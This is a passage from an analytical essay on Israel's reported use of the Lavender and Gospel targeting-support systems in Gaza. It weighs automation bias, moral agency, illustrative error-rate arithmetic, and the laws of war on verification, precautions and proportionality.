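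Conditions in both studies were very different from those the Israeli officers described. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft, whereas an officer reviewing a Lavender suggestion has to open other intelligence to check it. A short experiment also cannot show what happens after months of use. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so an officer who has seen many good suggestions may gradually stop checking. Nobody in either study had to meet a quota or answer to a unit that wanted more strikes, but one intelligence officer in Ynetnews's account recalled constant pressure to supply more targets.

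A soldier can also approve bad suggestions without any automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that personnel may be following standing procedures that require more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. This fits Abraham's account well, since his sources said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists. It also fits a remark by another officer in that investigation, quoted by Common Dreams, that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The officer knew that the software made mistakes and accepted them. Training officers to be more sceptical of AI would not have changed that decision. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that soldiers naturally defer to software, but they do not disprove the reports of 20-second reviews.

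### Objections that do not depend on automation bias

Some ethical objections would apply even if every officer judged the software's reliability correctly. In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), the legal scholars Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin argue that decision-support systems erode moral agency, a person's capacity to make a moral choice and take responsibility for it. They draw on the ethicists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that routine leaves people with less to decide and hides the fact that each decision is about someone's life. Shehabi and Lubin add that commanders already have a limited grasp of how intelligence staff produce their assessments, and are even less able to challenge a statistical correlation they only partly understand.

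Part of this objection applies to any large military bureaucracy, because commanders have always relied on intelligence they could not check themselves. But a commander can ask a human analyst what the evidence is and how sure they are of it. If nobody can answer those questions about an AI system's score, the commander takes responsibility for a judgement that no person has made.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) raises the related problem of digital dehumanisation, in which software reduces people to data points and others use those data to make decisions that harm them. An accurate score may protect a civilian better than a careless analyst would, provided someone looks beyond the score when it is wrong. In the 20-second review, the officer learned only that the target was male.

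Schwarz and Renic also object to the purpose of such systems. In a passage quoted by Klonowska and by Shehabi and Lubin, they write that targeting software built to work fast and produce many targets "will forever make difficult" any moral or legal restraint in the use of force. Shereshevsky, who helped to run the Israeli experiments, considers a similar problem more profound than automation bias. He and Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. Armies have often held back because they could not find and strike every lawful target. Software that suggests targets far faster than analysts can find them removes much of that limit, so an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

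"Forever" goes too far, since commanders choose how to use the time that software saves. Schmitt argues that this time lets analysts assess each target more thoroughly, and Rosen asks for much the same. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether an army fighting an enemy it deeply hates would have destroyed much less without the software. But the reports from Gaza are discouraging. Abraham's sources said that officers who ran short of targets lowered Lavender's cut-off to get more.

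Defenders of the software can also reply that people without it are hardly impartial. Rosen herself lists misidentification and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information to fit what one already believes, among the human errors that can get into the data. Schmitt adds laziness and indifference to accurate verification, which caused targeting failures long before AI. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support*, Schneier's (2026) blog post about the Israeli experiments, cites the paper's tables and reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

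These are good reasons not to assume that unaided human judgement is safer. They are a weaker defence of the software because, as Klonowska points out, people with the same biases choose its training data and decide what counts as suspicious. A model that wrongly treats a new phone number as a sign of militancy also applies that mistake to everyone in Gaza, while an analyst who makes the same mistake affects only their own cases. Engineers can correct the model for everyone at once, but only if officers properly check enough suggestions to discover the flaw.

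## Can attacks based on these systems comply with the laws of war?

International humanitarian law does not forbid armies to use software to find targets, so compliance depends on what they do with the results. Schmitt argues in his Lieber Institute analysis that the Gospel and Lavender should make compliance easier. A force with Israel's surveillance capacity collects more intelligence than its analysts can read, and overlooked or misrouted reports can contribute significantly to targeting errors. Software can give an analyst everything known about a building or a person and update it faster than people can, so analysts are less likely to rely on outdated data. Because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, Schmitt thinks it is at least arguable that failing to use such tools would sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

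Some critics accept part of this. In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) writes that one could even argue that a force with facial recognition must use it to confirm a target's identity. But she stresses that a face match establishes only identity, not whether the force may lawfully attack that person.

### From a score to a lawful target

Schmitt's argument works best for software that gives analysts more evidence to assess. It is much weaker where analysts treat a score as a reason to assess less, and Schmitt himself says the benefit depends on how accurate and reliable the process behind the output is. Human Rights Watch argues that an officer who cannot see how unreliable a score is ends up applying the law to information the officer cannot test. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject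 the common view that such tools merely assist. They argue that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can displace people from legally important decisions.

Andersin objects that deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires judging particular acts in their context. Software that looks for people who resemble known fighters finds correlations, which are weak evidence of what a person is doing. Schmitt would reply that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets whatever they are doing at the time, so the evidence an analyst needs is evidence of membership. But the International Committee of the Red Cross limits membership to people whose continuing function is to fight. Because Hamas also governed Gaza, a score could correctly identify a person's links to Hamas even if that person had no fighting role.

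Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, offers a useful way to locate such errors. He divides the process into stages and looks for precautions at each one, including precautions that do not depend on the officer who approves the target. Applied to the reports from Gaza, his main stages look like this:

| Stage | Question | How a civilian could become a target | What could catch the error |
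|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups may the force attack? | The definition of "Hamas operative" includes police or civil defence workers who do not fight | Lawyers review the definition, and review it again whenever someone widens it |
| Classification | Does this person belong to such a group? | A civilian has contacts or phone habits like a fighter's | Engineers measure the error rate at the cut-off in use; analysts look for evidence that the software has not already used |
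| Identification and location | Is the person at this address the one on the list? | A relative is carrying the target's phone | A separate source confirms who is there shortly before the strike |

A check at one stage cannot correct a mistake made at another. For example, if the definition of an operative includes civil defence workers, an analyst who correctly identifies a man as one will still approve him as a target. Wolf sees no sign that software helped decide which groups were lawful targets, but in practice the stages overlap because whoever labels the training data builds a definition of an operative into the software.

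Errors also accumulate when an army uses tools like Lavender and Where's Daddy?, because it has to both classify people and identify them. Wolf notes that soldiers who meet a person on the battlefield normally need to do only one or the other. If 90 percent of the people on a list are fighters, the tracking tool finds the right person 95 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, only about 86 percent of strikes would be aimed at a fighter from the list.

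Legal commentary on the duty to verify targets mostly discusses whether a target is a military objective, and less often whether the attacker has found the right one. Wolf argues convincingly that the duty covers every stage of targeting. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. If the duty ended once lawyers had approved a target on paper, an attacker could carelessly hit something else and still comply with it.

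### What a 10 percent error rate means

The reported error rate matters at the classification stage. As in Klonowska's example, "90 percent" can describe very different lists. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of Lavender's performance. In this example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 35,000 are fighters and 965,000 are civilians. It flags 90 percent of the fighters in every row, and only the share of civilians it classifies correctly changes.

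| Civilians it correctly clears | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31,500 | 96,500 | 75% |
| 99% | 31,500 | 9,650 | 23% |
| 99.64% | 31,500 | about 3,500 | 10% |

Even if the software correctly clears 99 percent of civilians, almost a quarter of the people on the list are civilians. To reduce that share to 10 percent, the software would have to clear more than 99.6 percent of civilians.

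Abraham's sources spoke of "errors" in about 10 percent of cases, but it is unclear what the cases were. The Ynetnews account, in which intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, suggests that they were names the software had flagged. In that case the figure is the share of names on the list that were errors, as in the last row. Andersin applies it to the reported 37,000 marked people and gets 3,700 who were not lawful targets. She also concludes that the military unlawfully targeted all 3,700, but this assumes that it attacked everyone on the list, which nobody has shown. A mistaken attack is also not automatically unlawful, because its legality depends on whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe that the target was lawful.

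The 10 percent figure may still understate the error rate. Whoever checked the sample presumably used the military's own definition of a correct identification. If that definition included people who did not fight, the check would have counted them as correct. It would have measured only how well the software followed the military's definition, which could itself have been unlawful.

Checking only a target's sex does little to solve this problem. If half of the 9,650 civilians in the second row are women, the check would remove those 4,825 and leave 4,825 men. In practice it would probably remove fewer, because software that learns from a list of male fighters will tend to flag men. Wolf says that an officer's check helps most when it adds a feature the software has not used. An independent report of what a man has been doing fits that description far better than his sex does. In the Lieber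 Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin concludes that such a superficial review can never satisfy the rule of distinction, even if it happened only occasionally. She is right if the review was the only check on whether the man was a fighter.

The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, an American blog post, calls a 90 percent success rate far better than expected and says American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan probably did considerably worse. The post offers no figures for this, but it is fair to ask for the comparison, since unaided analysts also make mistakes. The comparison must also account for the number of people attacked. An army that picks 50 targets by hand with a 20 percent error rate attacks ten of the wrong people, while one that attacks 37,000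 people with a 10 percent error rate attacks 3,700 of the wrong people.

### Can an army plead a lack of time?

Attackers need to take only those precautions that are feasible. A 1996 treaty text that Human Rights Watch cites describes these as precautions that are practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf takes this to mean that a check is feasible if its protection of civilians would outweigh its military disadvantages, which could include slower operations, the need for more staff, greater danger to the force's own troops or the escape of fighters.

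On this reading, the error rate affects what the law requires. Suppose an extra check would halve the errors on a list of 1,000 people. If 200 of them are civilians, the check removes 100 civilians from the list. If ten are civilians, it removes five, and a commander could more plausibly argue that the delay was not justified. The first precaution is therefore to measure the error rate, because without it nobody can weigh the benefit of the check against the delay. A minimum standard also applies, however much meeting it hampers military operations. Wolf argues that attacks could be indiscriminate if the software has an extremely high error rate and officers fail to correct its errors.

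Wolf's test leaves a gap, since an army can make checking harder by choosing to attack faster. Human Rights Watch tries to close this gap in its 2026 briefing, arguing that a party that shortens the time for verification by choosing an AI-enabled method of warfare cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. It cites a single article for this, by Dorsey and Bo, and no treaty provision or court ruling. The 1996 definition does not help much either, because "all circumstances" does not distinguish between pressures created by the enemy and those created by the attacker.

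The structure of the rule gives the argument better support. The duty applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and it covers the choice of means and methods. It therefore applies when a planner adopts a process that leaves 20 seconds per person. The planner could have allowed more time, even if an officer who joins the process later may not be able to. This is consistent with Wolf's account, which treats the choice between a slower human method and a faster software-assisted one as a decision that requires precautions.

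The argument is strongest for planned attacks on people at home. A man who returns to the same flat every evening will usually still be a possible target tomorrow, so an army that cannot review his case today can wait or assign another analyst. The argument is weaker when troops are under fire or a rocket crew is about to launch, because the enemy then sets the pace. Cases where the attacker chose the speed for a serious military reason, such as striking commanders before they go into hiding, fall in between. Schmitt notes that the tempo of a battle affects what counts as reasonable, and an army could say that a slow campaign would have led to deaths among its own soldiers. The army can legitimately weigh that risk, but the risk has to come from checking these particular targets, and a general wish to strike more people per day would not be enough.

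### How many civilian deaths per target?

Abraham's sources also described fixed allowances for killing bystanders. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. They said that on several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one senior commander. One officer said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

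The IDF denies that it works this way. Replying to a New York Times article about the same period, it says its regulations can require approval from a higher level of command when expected civilian harm passes certain thresholds, and describes this as standard practice in Western armies. It says commanders must always assess each attack, regardless of the thresholds, and that the regulations do not "generally" authorise an acceptable number of endangered civilians.

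A threshold of 20 civilians might mean that an officer must ask a superior before endangering more than 20, but must still decide whether 12 would be excessive. Or it might mean, as the sources describe, that any number up to 20 is acceptable. The written rule could be the same in both cases. One way to tell which applied would be to count how many proposed strikes officers rejected as disproportionate when the expected deaths were below the threshold. If they rejected almost none, they were treating the threshold as an allowance.

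A fixed limit on civilian deaths cannot replace the legal judgement because the law compares expected civilian harm with the advantage of a particular attack. One junior operative may be preparing to fire a rocket while another of the same rank guards a storeroom that the army has already bypassed. Fifteen civilian deaths might be defensible in an attack on the first and plainly excessive in an attack on the second. Andersin points out that an analyst can estimate civilian deaths as a number but has no comparable unit for military advantage. The precautions rule also applies when expected deaths are below the limit. If waiting an hour would reduce them from 15 to 2 without losing the target, the attacker should wait, even if the limit is 20.

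Case-by-case judgement can be inconsistent. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment by Daniel Statman and colleagues in which academic and military experts could not agree on the greatest acceptable loss of civilian life. If experts differ that much, a fixed ceiling could at least restrain the most permissive commanders, provided that others did not treat it as permission to kill that many civilians. Dorsey warns of that danger in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), arguing that over-reliance on computational models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

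The expected number of deaths is uncertain. Schmitt writes that neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm, but RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* cites reports that the Gospel's output includes the likely number of civilian casualties. Whichever tool produces the estimate, a count based on mobile phones can be too low, so an attack that appears proportionate may not be.

The alleged allowances for bystander deaths could lead to many more deaths than Lavender's errors. If an army attacked 100 people from a list that was 90 percent accurate, it would misidentify ten. If it allowed up to 15 bystander deaths per attack, the 100 attacks could kill as many as 1,500 more people. Many strikes would kill fewer than the maximum, but even an average of one bystander per strike would mean ten times as many deaths as the misidentifications. Better software would not protect these bystanders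 unless the army also lowered the limit.

### Homes and "power targets"

A fighter's home does not become a military objective merely because he sleeps there, but attacking him at home may still be lawful if the expected harm to his family and neighbours is not excessive and the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Andersin objects to bombing a family without first verifying whether each member is taking part in hostilities. This objection does not quite fit the usual legal analysis, in which the relatives are bystanders whose deaths the attacker must count and try to avoid.

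The precautions rule, which requires officers to look for a less harmful time or place to attack, is the harder one to satisfy. Wolf observes that choosing to attack a man at home appears to maximise the harm to civilians. An army could defend that choice if it had no other realistic way to reach him, for example because he spent the rest of his time in tunnels. But one of Abraham's sources said that the military bombed suspected fighters at home "without hesitation, as a first option". If that was the practice, officers were not looking for a less harmful alternative. A tool that sends an alert when the target gets home makes the practice harder to defend, because the same phone data could in principle show when he leaves.

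Whether it is lawful to attack "power targets", the high-rises and public buildings in the original +972 Magazine article, depends partly on the purpose of the attack. Making civilians angry enough to put pressure on Hamas is a political effect, not the definite military advantage that the law requires. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

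A Hamas office on one floor could make the building a lawful target, even if planners also hoped for a political effect, but only the military value of destroying the office would count in the proportionality assessment. Destroying a whole tower is difficult to justify if a smaller weapon could destroy only the office. In his case for better information, Schmitt writes that knowing which part of a building the enemy uses may let planners choose tactics that spare the rest. Planners who have that information and destroy the whole building anyway have a weaker excuse than planners who never had it. The article expressly linked the Gospel only to family homes, so it is unknown whether software suggested any of these towers.

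### What if every strike is lawful?

Shereshevsky and Shany are concerned that software lets an army destroy far more without breaking any rule. This can happen because the law judges proportionality attack by attack. Some lawyers allow an attacker to consider the advantage of an attack "as a whole", but that does not usually extend to adding up the civilian harm of an entire war. If one lawful strike kills two civilians, a thousand similar strikes can kill two thousand, and each may still pass the test. Armies used to know of too few targets to carry out so many strikes, which gave civilians a protection that the law did not.

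Kochavi's figures give a rough idea of how far that protection may have shrunk, since 100 targets a day is about 730 times as many as 50 a year. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the software because it sets an ordinary year against a short period of intense fighting, when any army would put more people and intelligence into finding targets. Kochavi gave a much smaller ratio in 2022, when, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he said that the military now found as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a twelvefold increase. Mimran told AFCEA that the Gospel provides around 200 targets in seven to ten days, which is 30 to 43 times as fast as a team of 20 to 30 officers, who would need around 300 days. The real figure depends on what counts as a target and how many people are working, but even a twelvefold increase would remove much of the old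 limit.

Shereshevsky and Shany explore a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. One version would presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow these strikes to endanger civilians only when the target is high-value. Either version would restrict the practice that Abraham's sources described, of bombing junior operatives at home, which became worthwhile because targets took little effort to produce. A strike below the fixed threshold would still need an individual assessment, so the threshold would not work like the alleged allowances.

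Shereshevsky acknowledges serious difficulties with the rule. States would have to agree on what makes a target high-value, and an army at war has a strong incentive to define the term broadly. The rule could also encourage the defending side to shield more fighters and equipment from software-assisted strikes by placing them among civilians.

An army could also evade a rule limited to software by recording the software's suggestion as an analyst's own discovery, which outsiders would struggle to disprove. Such a rule might push commanders back to slower methods in cases where the software would have given them better information about civilians. A stricter limit on all planned strikes in populated areas would avoid both problems and protect people regardless of how the army found its target. But it would constrain every air force, including those that don't use AI, so it would be much harder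 to get states to agree.
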